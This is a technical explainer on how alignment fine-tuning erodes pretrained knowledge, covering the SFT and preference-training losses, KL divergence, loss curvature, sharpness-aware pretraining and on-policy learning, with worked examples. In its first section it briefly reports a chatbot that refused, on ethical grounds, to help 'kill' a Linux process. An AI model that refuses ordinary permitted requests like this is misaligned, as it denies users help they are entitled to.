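# Catastrophic forgetting of pretrained knowledge during alignment fine-tuning

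## What alignment training changes, and what counts as forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities in a neural network after training on something new. Developers train language models in stages, and each new stage risks causing it. Pretraining on large text corpora gives a model most of its facts and skills, which are its pretrained knowledge. Alignment fine-tuning then trains the model to follow instructions, match human preferences or refuse harmful requests. It changes the same weights (the numbers inside the network) that hold the pretrained knowledge, so some of that knowledge may be lost. Many papers use the same term for a different problem, the loss of safety behaviour when someone fine-tunes an already aligned model.

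An invented case shows the difficulty. A pretrained model receives the unfinished sentence "Mixing household bleach with ammonia gives off a toxic gas called" and continues with "chloramine", which is right. A user then asks the aligned version of the same model which gas the mixture gives off, and the right answer does not come. There are three possible causes:

- The fact is gone from the weights, and no wording of the question will bring it back.
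- The weights still hold the fact but the model no longer brings it up. Another prompt or a little retraining would restore it. This is access loss.
- The model declines to answer, because safety training has taught it to refuse questions that resemble a request for a recipe.

A test that marks answers right or wrong gives all three a zero. The third happens even with harmless questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reproduces a chatbot's reply to a user who wanted to "kill" a Linux process. The model declined on ethical grounds to harm a process "or any other living being". Lambert adds that the instructions a company puts before every conversation also contribute to such refusals, along with training.

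### The stages and what each one rewards

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, and the loss is low when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. This objective does not require the model to answer questions. Lambert points out that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web.

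Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. The data are prompts paired with example answers, and the loss for one example is −log p(answer), summed over the answer's tokens, where p(answer) is the probability the model gives to the supplied answer. The model gets credit only for the supplied wording, not for an equally true answer in other words. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) had about 40 contractors write such answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, and used about 13,000 training prompts. They trained for 16 passes over the data because people preferred the answers of models trained for longer, even though the loss on held-out examples began to worsen after the first pass.

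Preference training uses judgements of which answer is better. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), contractors rank several answers to one prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. For each pair its loss is −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where r is the score, w the preferred answer, l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The language model then writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability towards answers that score well. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. The quantity that PPO maximised for InstructGPT was

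r(y) − β · log [p(y) / s(y)]

where y is an answer, p the policy in training, s the model as it stood after SFT, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from s. The anchor here is the SFT model and not GPT-3, so the penalty does nothing to reverse whatever SFT has already displaced (although Ouyang and colleagues also tried GPT-3 as the anchor and got similar results).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Its loss is

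−log σ( β · log [p(w) / b(w)] − β · log [p(l) / b(l)] )

with b for the probabilities of a frozen reference model, often the SFT checkpoint. Only the gap between the two log-ratios matters. Lambert notes that in practice both answers often lose probability during training, the rejected one faster. The lost probability has to go somewhere, and it goes to answers that appear in neither half of the pair.

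Safety training is SFT or preference training with harmful prompts, where the rewarded answer is a refusal or a safe reply. It doesn't need a separate loss function. InstructGPT had little safety training. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and the model usually followed even harmful instructions. Refusals therefore probably explain little of InstructGPT's drop in benchmark performance.

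The most recent addition is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, mostly mathematics and code. A program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers the model wrote for the same prompt. A fact that isn't needed for any training problem doesn't affect the reward.

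The amounts of data have changed a great deal across three recipes that Lambert treats as canonical. Two of them are Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, and the recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025.

| | InstructGPT | Tülu 3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 prompts, answers by people | about 1 million examples, mostly from other models | over 100,000 reasoning samples at the start, about 800,000 samples later |
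| Preference training | 33,000 prompts for the reward model, 31,000 for PPO | about 1 million pairs | reward models in the final stage |
| Checkable tasks | none | about 10,000 prompts | large-scale, until scores stop rising |

DeepSeek R1 also departs from that order, with a large round of SFT between two rounds of reinforcement learning. Some 2026 recipes go further and train separate specialist models, then merge them by having one student model learn from all of them at once. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 merges nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 merges more than ten.

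Because alignment has many stages, the base policy is defined as the model just before the stage under study. It may be a raw pretrained model or one that has already been through several rounds of alignment. Two of the main comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning start from "instruct" models, which have already had alignment training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses a Qwen 2.5 model of 3 billion parameters for its language tasks, and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion. What such a model forgets may be something it learned in alignment rather than in pretraining. Chen and colleagues include two safety datasets among their tests of forgetting, so their average combines losses of pretrained knowledge with losses of earlier alignment training.

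### Whose answers the model learns from

On-policy data are answers sampled from the current model during training, while off-policy data are answers from people, another model or an earlier version of the same model.

Shenfeld and colleagues compare the losses of SFT and reinforcement learning, which have nearly the same formula. SFT minimises the average of −log p(y) over answers y from a fixed outside source. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning minimises the average of −A(y) · log p(y) over answers from the model itself, where A, the advantage, is the reward of an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. The two differences are that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and gives bad answers negative weight.

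The first difference matters most for answers to which the model assigns low probability. If a contractor's answer has a probability of one in two, its SFT loss is 0.7. At one in a million, the loss is 13.8, and training pushes the model strongly towards text it would almost never have written. In on-policy training, the model would almost never sample that answer, so training would not push it towards the answer.

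SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy, and PPO-style RLHF is on-policy. DPO is usually off-policy because it uses preference pairs collected before training starts, but people apply the terms loosely to it. The Tülu 3 recipe describes its pairs as on-policy because some of the answers come from the model that DPO will train. That description is accurate for the first update and slightly less accurate after each later one. At the other extreme, Lambert mentions Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, for which Qwen 3 32B generated the preferred answers and Qwen 3 0.6B generated the rejected ones.

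The SFT loss also does not require outside data. Chen and colleagues test a method they call Self-SFT, in which the model learns from its own correct answers, all sampled before training began. This is still off-policy by the definition above, since the answers come from an earlier version of the model. They also test a variant that samples new answers at the start of each pass through the data, which they call approximately on-policy. These hybrids help separate the effects of the loss and the data on forgetting, because a plain comparison of SFT with PPO changes both at once.

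### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over answers y,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

The result is in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order.

Suppose there are three possible answers to a prompt. The base policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the tuned model gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. From base to tuned, the divergence is

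0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.1682 + 0.1216 + 0.1386 ≈ 0.092 nats

and from tuned to base it is

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats.

The gap is small here, but it grows quickly when training nearly eliminates an answer. If training had led to probabilities of 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, the divergence from base to tuned would be about 0.89 nats and from tuned to base only about 0.23. The base-to-tuned direction weights each answer by its probability under the base model, so it rises sharply when old answers almost disappear. Shenfeld and colleagues use this direction, on prompts from the new task, when they relate forgetting to distance. The penalty in RLHF uses the opposite direction, from tuned to base, partly because it is easy to estimate. Training already produces samples from the tuned model,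 and averaging ln p(y) − ln b(y) over them takes almost no extra work.

Researchers use "forward KL" and "reverse KL" in two senses. Relative to the base policy, forward KL is KL(base ‖ tuned) and reverse KL is KL(tuned ‖ base). Relative to the training target, forward KL is KL(target ‖ trained) and reverse KL is KL(trained ‖ target), which need not involve the base policy. Lambert uses "reverse" in both senses within a single chapter. When Chen and colleagues describe SFT as minimising forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL, they mean relative to the training target. The only reliable way to avoid confusion is to write out both distributions in order.

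The methods also have different targets. In SFT, the target is the distribution the supplied answers came from, which may be close to the base policy or far from it. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the base policy, the best attainable policy gives each answer a probability proportional to b(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where b(y) is the answer's base probability and r(y) is its reward. With the base policy from the example, a reward of 1 for the first answer and 0 for the others, and β = 1, the target probabilities are about 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. The first answer becomes more likely, while the other two keep the three-to-two ratio they had in the base policy. If every answer in an SFT dataset is the first one, the target is 1, 0 and 0, which does not preserve that ratio.

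### Where the idea comes from

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) found the problem in networks of a few dozen units, as they report in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 4 + 1, until it had learned them all, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. After one round on the twos, the network could no longer do the ones correctly, and it made errors even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. A second experiment copied a memory study in which people learned one list of word pairs and then a competing list. At a point where people still recalled about half of the first list, the network recalled almost none of it. A slower learning rate, more hidden units, extra practice on the old material and freezing some of the weights all failed to solve the problem,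 but it did not arise when the network was taught both lists together.

Robert French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) attributes catastrophic forgetting to overlap. Such a network spreads each item over many weights and uses each weight for many items, so an update for new material also changes old outputs (interference). The same overlap lets a network generalise to inputs it has never seen. A lookup table is stable, in that it never forgets, but it cannot generalise. People call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity, and most remedies give up some of one to gain some of the other. The simplest remedy, from the mid-1990s, is rehearsal, which means continuing to mix old material into the new.

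It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The networks of 1989 started from random weights and were trained only on the task. In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington reported that pretraining on a broad sample of structured data largely removed the interference, because new items then resemble what the network already represents. Modern language models are pretrained far more extensively, which is a reason to expect milder losses than the word "catastrophic" suggests.

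Ouyang and colleagues brought the concern about forgetting to alignment in their InstructGPT paper. They found that RLHF lowered scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation, and they called the loss an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining text into the PPO updates, a form of rehearsal, recovered much of the loss, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on all of these except HellaSwag.

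### Averages and single questions

Alignment taxes of this kind are differences between average scores, and an average can stand still while its contents change. Here are ten questions before and after training:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| After | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |

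A model can score six out of ten both before and after fine-tuning, even though it now gets questions 2 and 5 wrong and questions 7 and 9 right. Item-level forgetting, the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, is then 20%, and the model has lost a third of what it could answer at the start. The change in the average score is always the gains minus the losses, which here is zero.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for counting this way because remembering one fact, such as the name of a US president, does not make up for forgetting another. That seems right for factual knowledge. For a skill such as arithmetic, where one sum is much like the next, averaging loses less information. Chen and colleagues measure forgetting as the mean fall in accuracy over several other tasks, so gains can cancel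 losses between tasks as well as within them.

Counting the questions a model answers correctly before training and incorrectly afterward can overstate forgetting. On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from lucky guesses, which Harmon and colleagues correct for. Random sampling of answers adds more. If a model answers a question correctly on 70% of attempts both before and after training, any single comparison has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of counting that question as forgotten.

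The item count also does not separate the causes in the bleach example. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge, and some lost skills do return with the right prompt. Their error analysis found another cause that has little to do with knowledge. Some models trained heavily on code put their answers inside Python programs, or replied with a number where the test required the letter of an option, and the scoring software could miss a correct answer. Format errors also inflate gains, because a pretrained model that does not keep to the answer format gets a score that understates its knowledge, and alignment training then appears to teach it facts. For this reason, Harmon and colleagues gave the pretrained models a few worked examples of the format.

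## Theory of interference between new training and old knowledge

A model with only two weights is enough to show how the overlap that Robert French described leads to forgetting.

### A single gradient step

In an example with invented numbers, a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers in the input and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The model gives the right output for an old input, (1, 0.2). Training then moves to a new input, (0.2, 1), for which the output is too low by 1.

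With a squared-error loss, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the input, so it adds some multiple c of (0.2, 1) to them. The output on the new input rises by c × (0.2² + 1²) = 1.04c, and the output on the old input rises by c × (1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.4c. Removing the whole error requires c = 1/1.04, which leaves the old output too high by 0.4/1.04, or about 0.38. A smaller learning rate spreads the change over more steps, but the ratio between the two rises is the same on every step, so the old output still ends up about 0.38 too high.

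The 0.4 is the inner product of the two inputs and measures their overlap. If it were zero, the old output would not change. Overlap can also help. If the old output had started 0.38 too low, training on the new input alone would have corrected it.

This model forgets even though it has enough capacity to fit both outputs. Adding about (−0.21, 1.04) to the weights would correct the new output without changing the old one, and that change is only 8% longer than the one gradient descent makes. Training on the new input alone can't produce it, because every step points along (0.2, 1). Alternating between the two inputs, which is the simplest form of rehearsal, does reach it. Correcting the old output puts the new one off by 0.15, correcting the new one then puts the old one off by 0.06, and the errors shrink toward zero as this continues.

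For a small enough change in the weights, a neural network's output is nearly a linear function of the weights, even though it is not a weighted sum of the inputs. The gradient of the output, which lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each weight, then takes the place of the input in the discussion above. Two prompts interfere when their gradients have a large inner product, which can happen even if the prompts share no words.

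Shared vocabulary seems to be a poor guide to interference. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) argued in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* that preference pairs worded like general-capability data should have overlapping gradients and so do more damage in DPO. But when they sorted pairs into five groups by similarity of wording, the average benchmark loss did not rise steadily with similarity. It was 0.95 points for the least similar group, 1.43 for the next and 0.73 for the one after. Sorting by the difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers predicted the losses better, with 0.38 points lost in the lowest-risk group and 2.19 in the highest. Kim and colleagues attribute this to larger weight changes from pairs whose answers differ more in length, an explanation based on how far the weights move rather than on gradient overlap.

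### From changed outputs to lost performance

A Taylor expansion gives the effect of one step on the old loss. Let v be the gradient of the old loss, u the gradient of the new loss, η the learning rate, and H the Hessian of the old loss, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in every direction. The step moves the weights by −η · u, and the old loss changes by approximately

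−η · (u · v) + ½ · η² · (uᵀHu)

The first term depends on whether the two gradients point the same way. If they do, the step lowers both losses; if they point in opposing directions, it raises the old loss. The second term is the curvature of the old loss along the new gradient.

When the model already fits the old data, the old loss is at a minimum and v is zero, so only the curvature term remains. Curvature is never negative at a minimum, so a small step in any direction either raises the old loss or leaves it unchanged. In the two-weight illustration, with half the squared error as the loss, the curvature term is ½ · η² · 0.4². A single step with η = 1/1.04 removes the new error and raises the old loss by 0.074, which is half the square of the unrounded 0.38 error.

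Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to language models in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. Pretraining runs for so many steps that the gradient of the pretraining loss is small by the end, so curvature should account for most of the forgetting. This is reasonable for the average loss, but the average gradient can be near zero because large gradients on individual documents cancel out. A fact the model has only half learned probably still has a sizeable gradient of its own, so an alignment step could strengthen or weaken it. The model could therefore forget individual facts even if the average loss barely changes.

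### Distance, number of steps and learning rate

Where curvature dominates, fine-tuning raises the old loss by about ½ · D² · κ, where D is the distance between the starting and final weights and κ is the curvature of the old loss in that direction. Moving ten times as far in the same direction therefore raises the loss about a hundred times as much, for example by about 0.1 nats instead of 0.001. Overlap between the old and new data affects this rise through κ. If moving in a direction doesn't change any old output, κ is zero and the old loss doesn't rise.

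Small learning rates are not safer in themselves if the model ends up in the same place, despite the η² in the expansion. For example, one step of length 1 and a hundred steps of length 0.01 in the same direction both increase the old loss by exactly ½ · κ. The curvature terms of the short steps add up to only a hundredth of the long step's, but after the first short step the model is no longer at the minimum, so each later step also adds a first-order term, and these terms make up the difference.

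The number of steps matters because it affects distance. If all the steps point the same way, doubling their number doubles the distance and quadruples the forgetting. If they point in random directions, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so doubling the steps doubles the forgetting. Real fine-tuning presumably lies somewhere in between.

A small learning rate can reduce forgetting because the model learns less. But Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, report that small rates preserve more pretrained knowledge even among models trained to the same SFT loss. The two-weight model can't explain this, because in linear regression with more weights than data, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point whatever the learning rate, as long as the rate is low enough for training to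 converge.

Noise is one possible reason that a lower learning rate causes less forgetting. Each update uses a small batch of examples, so it has a random part as well as a useful part. Suppose the useful parts must add up to 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, this takes 10 steps, and the squared distance due to noise is proportional to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. At a rate of 0.01, it takes 100 steps, and the squared distance is proportional to 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. In this example, cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten reduces noise-driven forgetting by the same factor.

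Rofin and colleagues favour an explanation based on the path training takes. Along individual updates of a 1-billion-parameter model, they found that the new loss fell with diminishing returns as the step got longer, while the model's internal representations rotated roughly in proportion to step length. Large steps therefore reach the same loss with more representation drift. As an invented example, suppose a step of length s lowers the new loss by s − s²/2 and rotates the representations by s. A step of 0.1 then produces 1.05 units of rotation per unit of loss removed, and a step of 0.8 produces 1.67.

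They reproduce the effect in a diagonal network, a toy model in which each effective weight is the product of two trained numbers. Starting from pretrained weights, runs with large steps erased many features that the new task did not need, while runs with small steps kept more of them, though both fitted the new data almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the path training takes can affect forgetting in a nonlinear model. It is weaker evidence about language models, because two models with the same SFT loss can lie at very different distances from the pretrained weights. High learning rates may forget more partly because they move the weights further, which the D² in the formula already covers.

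Under either explanation, the benefit of lowering the learning rate should level off at low rates, because the noise and the waste from overlong steps both shrink towards zero. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in models of 6 million parameters. Below a certain rate, training followed essentially the same path, and halving the rate doubled the number of steps without improving retention.

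### Sharp and flat minima

A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it and flat if it rises slowly. Since forgetting depends on κ as well as D, two pretrained models with the same loss can forget very different amounts after the same amount of fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues conclude that developers should choose pretraining methods for flatness as well as low pretraining loss.

Nobody knows during pretraining which direction fine-tuning will move the weights, so researchers have tried methods that lower curvature in general. The main one is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step it moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss is low all around, but it roughly doubles the computation per step. A high learning rate during pretraining has a similar effect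 without the extra computation. Gradient descent becomes unstable where the largest curvature exceeds about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a high rate keeps the model out of the sharpest regions. When the rate falls towards the end of pretraining, that limit rises and the model can settle somewhere sharper.

In 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after standard pretraining and 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss. Watts and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on a further 50 billion tokens, with either SAM or the usual optimizer. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version had a slightly lower benchmark average, 42.9 against 43.2. Its average fell 35% less after SFT on Tülu 3's instruction data, and 31% less after SFT on one mathematics set. SAM brought no improvement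 on a music dataset, and they have no explanation for this.

Watts and colleagues also compared the quadratic estimate with the measured rise in pretraining loss. The estimate was usually too high. It was close at low fine-tuning rates but became much too high as the rate increased, so it is more useful as a rough upper bound than as a prediction. SAM models had lower curvature in the fine-tuning direction, and they infer that flatness, not a shorter distance, explains the gain. The lower curvature is consistent with this, but does not by itself show that the distances were equal.

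Curvature may also explain catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage. Watts and colleagues found that curvature in the fine-tuning direction grew with the number of pretraining tokens, and Rofin and colleagues attribute the growth to the falling learning rate.

Marek and colleagues instead attribute forgetting to the model running out of capacity. They fine-tuned two small models on Spanish with a penalty on changes to their earlier predictions. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one pretrained on 17,000 could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. This differs from interference in the two-weight model, where a solution to both tasks existed but training did not find it.

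Capacity can't be the whole explanation, though. Marek and colleagues also pretrained models of the same size to the same loss with different learning rates, and those trained with higher rates forgot less. Watts and colleagues likewise found that SAM reduced forgetting at equal model size and pretraining loss. Models matched on both have presumably used similar amounts of capacity, so curvature is the obvious candidate explanation for the difference.

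### Task similarity, model size and order

In the two-weight illustration, more overlap always means more damage because the error on the new input is fixed at 1. Usually, though, a model that has learned a similar task already does fairly well on the new one. Suppose one underlying rule gives the right answers to both inputs, and the inputs have length 1 and meet at an angle θ. There is little to correct if the inputs are nearly identical, and if they are at right angles there is a lot to correct but none of the correction affects the old output. The damage in this case is greatest at intermediate similarity, since the squared error on the old input is proportional to sin²θ · cos²θ, which is 0.03 at 10°, 0.25 at 45° and 0.03 again at 80°.

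In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) proved when forgetting in linear regression is worst for moderately similar tasks. Their second task is a copy of the first with a fraction α of the input dimensions randomly rotated, so a higher α means less similar tasks. If the model has far more parameters than the data have dimensions, the worst-case expected forgetting (suitably scaled) is α²(1 − α)². This is zero when the tasks are identical or completely rotated, and peaks at 0.0625 when half the dimensions are rotated. If the data use every dimension the model has, the result is 2α, which rises as the tasks become less similar. Small neural networks trained on scrambled images of digits behaved in much the same way.

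Extra parameters therefore help a great deal with dissimilar tasks but do not eliminate forgetting. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that widening a nonlinear network helps only if it makes the network "lazy", meaning that its internal features change little during training. It is hard to say whether a language model has spare capacity, because although it has billions of parameters, pretraining on trillions of tokens may leave few directions free of old knowledge.

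*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies overlap between answers instead of between gradients. In its model, old and new behaviour are two bell curves, and training aims at a mixture that keeps both. Training shifts the old curve only through answers that could belong to either one, so this effect shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between the curves. The standard measure of their overlap is exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance in standard deviations. The overlap is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 6. Separating the curves protects the shape of the old behaviour, but the model can still stop producing it if training keeps lowering its probability.

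Task order also affects forgetting, at least over long sequences. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) considers linear tasks that a single set of weights could solve together. If each task is drawn at random, expected forgetting after k rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/k^¼, however many dimensions the problem has. This is the alternating correction from the two-weight example on a larger scale. But a bad order can prevent this decline, and *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) constructs a sequence in d dimensions for which forgetting never falls below 1/8 − 1/(4d).

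Researchers agree less about where to put similar tasks. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, advise placing dissimilar tasks next to each other. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, derive upper bounds on forgetting for a single pass through each task's data. These bounds favour spacing similar tasks out in some conditions and grouping them in others. Grouping worked better in their experiments with small image classifiers, where moving two similar tasks from adjacent positions to opposite ends of a six-task sequence cut final accuracy from 23.6% to 21.7% on one benchmark and from 75.4% to 73.6% on the other.

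More data per task also increased forgetting in these experiments. Going from 1,500 to 5,000 examples per task lowered final accuracy on scrambled digits from 72.5% to 57.9%. More examples also meant more updates, so this may again be an effect of distance. The bounds are less informative because they measure forgetting as distance from the old task's best weights, so a move along a perfectly flat direction counts as forgetting even though no old answer changes.

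The results on task order are of limited use for alignment because pretraining always comes first, only a few stages follow, and developers rarely return to the earlier data in full. The results on pairs of tasks and on rehearsal are closer to what developers do.

### How far the theory reaches

All these results assume small steps, linear models, convex losses or very simple distributions. Fine-tuning a large model may take it well outside the region where a quadratic formula is accurate, as Watts and colleagues' check shows.

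No one can measure the full curvature of a large model on everything it has learned. The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and the pretraining data are often private. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) report in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* that even finding the single largest curvature can take hundreds of compute-intensive calculations, which is why most studies of curvature use models of around 10 million parameters.

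A less computationally demanding method measures the loss only in the direction of the update that fine-tuning would make. It finds the longest step in that direction before the loss on a sample of pretraining data starts to rise, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with mostly mathematical fine-tuning data, the loss on general web text began to rise after a step only about a tenth as long as for the other test sets. A mixture with about 70% pretraining data allowed the longest step before any of the tested losses rose. In training runs, the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge came at about 60%, so the estimate was a useful guide to how much pretraining data to include.

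Kalra and colleagues treat a short safe step as a sign of high curvature. In the second-order expansion, however, the safe step length is 2(u · v)/(uᵀHu), so it is also short when the old and new gradients are nearly orthogonal. Adding pretraining data to the mixture probably brings the gradients closer in direction, regardless of its effect on curvature.

The average pretraining loss is also a poor measure of whether a model retains individual facts. If one pretraining document in a million states a certain fact, raising the loss on that document by 5 nats increases the average by only 0.000005 nats. A direction in parameter space can therefore be nearly flat for the average loss but steep for that fact.

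## Theory and small-model experiments on learning from a model's own outputs

Explanations based on curvature take the new training data as given. But most prompts have many acceptable answers, and training on some of them would change a model's behaviour much more than training on others. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT because training on a model's own answers (on-policy training) leads to a solution close to the base policy. Their mathematics covers only why on-policy training stays close, and the evidence that staying close protects old tasks is experimental.

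### The closest policy that is always right

Shenfeld and colleagues assume a pass-or-fail reward. Sampling answers from the current policy and discarding the ones that fail gives a new distribution that is always correct. They prove that no other always-correct distribution is closer to the current policy, as measured by KL(new ‖ current).

For example, a base policy gives a wrong answer A with probability 0.6, a correct answer B with probability 0.3 and another correct answer C with probability 0.1. Filtering removes A and divides the other two probabilities by the pass rate of 0.4, which gives B 0.75 and C 0.25. The distance from the base policy is

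0.75 · ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.1) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 nats.

SFT on a teacher that always answers C produces a policy that always answers C, at a distance of ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats. Both policies are always right.

The proof takes one line. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers, with p the current policy,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ filtered p) − ln(pass rate).

The second term is 0.92 nats for every q here, and is unavoidable if q is never wrong. The first term is zero only if q is the filtered distribution. For the teacher it is ln(1/0.25) ≈ 1.39 nats, because the teacher drops B even though B was correct.

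If the teacher gave B three times as often as C, SFT would lead to exactly the filtered policy and so end up no further from the base policy. But the SFT loss doesn't favour such a teacher, and the distance has no upper limit, because it grows as the teacher's answer becomes less likely under the base policy.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected policy-gradient update equals the SFT update on the model's own correct answers, multiplied by the pass rate. The model draws new answers at every step. Shenfeld and colleagues treat this as alternating between filtering the current policy's answers for correctness and fitting the model to those that remain. They prove that, under certain conditions, this process converges to the policy with the smallest KL(trained ‖ base) among the always-correct policies the model can represent.

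The theorem is stated for a convex family of policies, but its proof relies on an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family. The proof also assumes that every policy in the family gives every answer some probability and that one of these policies is always correct. A policy that gives wrong answers some probability cannot always be correct, so the theorem makes sense only if the always-correct policy is a limit that training approaches.

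The reward must also be binary, which excludes most preference training because reward models give graded scores. If a reward model scored C even slightly above B, the policy with the highest reward would always answer C, at the same 2.30 nats as copying the teacher. Only a KL penalty or early stopping would prevent this.

### Where small steps lead

The proof also requires that each fit to the filtered distribution be exact, or that the errors have a finite sum. Ordinary policy gradient instead takes one small step before sampling again, and this difference matters even in the three-answer example.

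In this example, the policy has one adjustable score per answer, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training follows the exact gradient without a KL penalty. Each score changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the pass rate. At the start, B's score rises at 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and C's at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the gap between them widens. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, it gives B with probability 0.95 and C with probability 0.04. The ratio of B to C has risen from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1.

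With further training, C disappears and the policy ends at B alone, 1.20 nats from the base policy instead of 0.92. This does not contradict the theorem, because the probability of a wrong answer shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so the errors add up without limit.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* for a model that first chooses a reasoning strategy and then writes an answer. Without a KL penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. With a KL penalty towards the base policy, however weak, training to convergence preserves the relative probabilities that the base policy gave to valid strategies. In the three-answer example, the valid answers would end up with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, as in the filtered distribution.

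Shenfeld and colleagues ran their main comparisons without a KL penalty, so their theorem probably overstates how close reinforcement learning stays. Policy gradient still ends much closer to the base policy than the teacher that always answers C. It tends towards nearby solutions but doesn't reliably reach the nearest one.

### The two directions of KL

The theorem minimises KL(trained ‖ base), while the empirical law in the same paper relates forgetting to KL(base ‖ trained). The filtered policy, like every always-correct policy, gives A a probability of zero. The term for A in KL(base ‖ trained) is then 0.6 · ln(0.6/0), which is infinite, so this divergence cannot rank always-correct policies.

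A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so measured values are finite. A decomposition in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps to interpret them. If g is the base policy's pass rate and z the trained policy's, KL(base ‖ trained) is the sum of three parts:

- the divergence between the pass rates, g · ln(g/z) + (1 − g) · ln[(1 − g)/(1 − z)]
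- g times the divergence within the correct answers
- 1 − g times the divergence within the wrong answers.

In the example, the first part is 2.09 nats for any policy that is right 99% of the time. Keeping B and C in their original ratio adds nothing to this, while giving B a probability of 0.01 and C a probability of 0.98 adds 1.15 nats. If accuracy rises to 99.9%, the first part grows to 3.47 nats.

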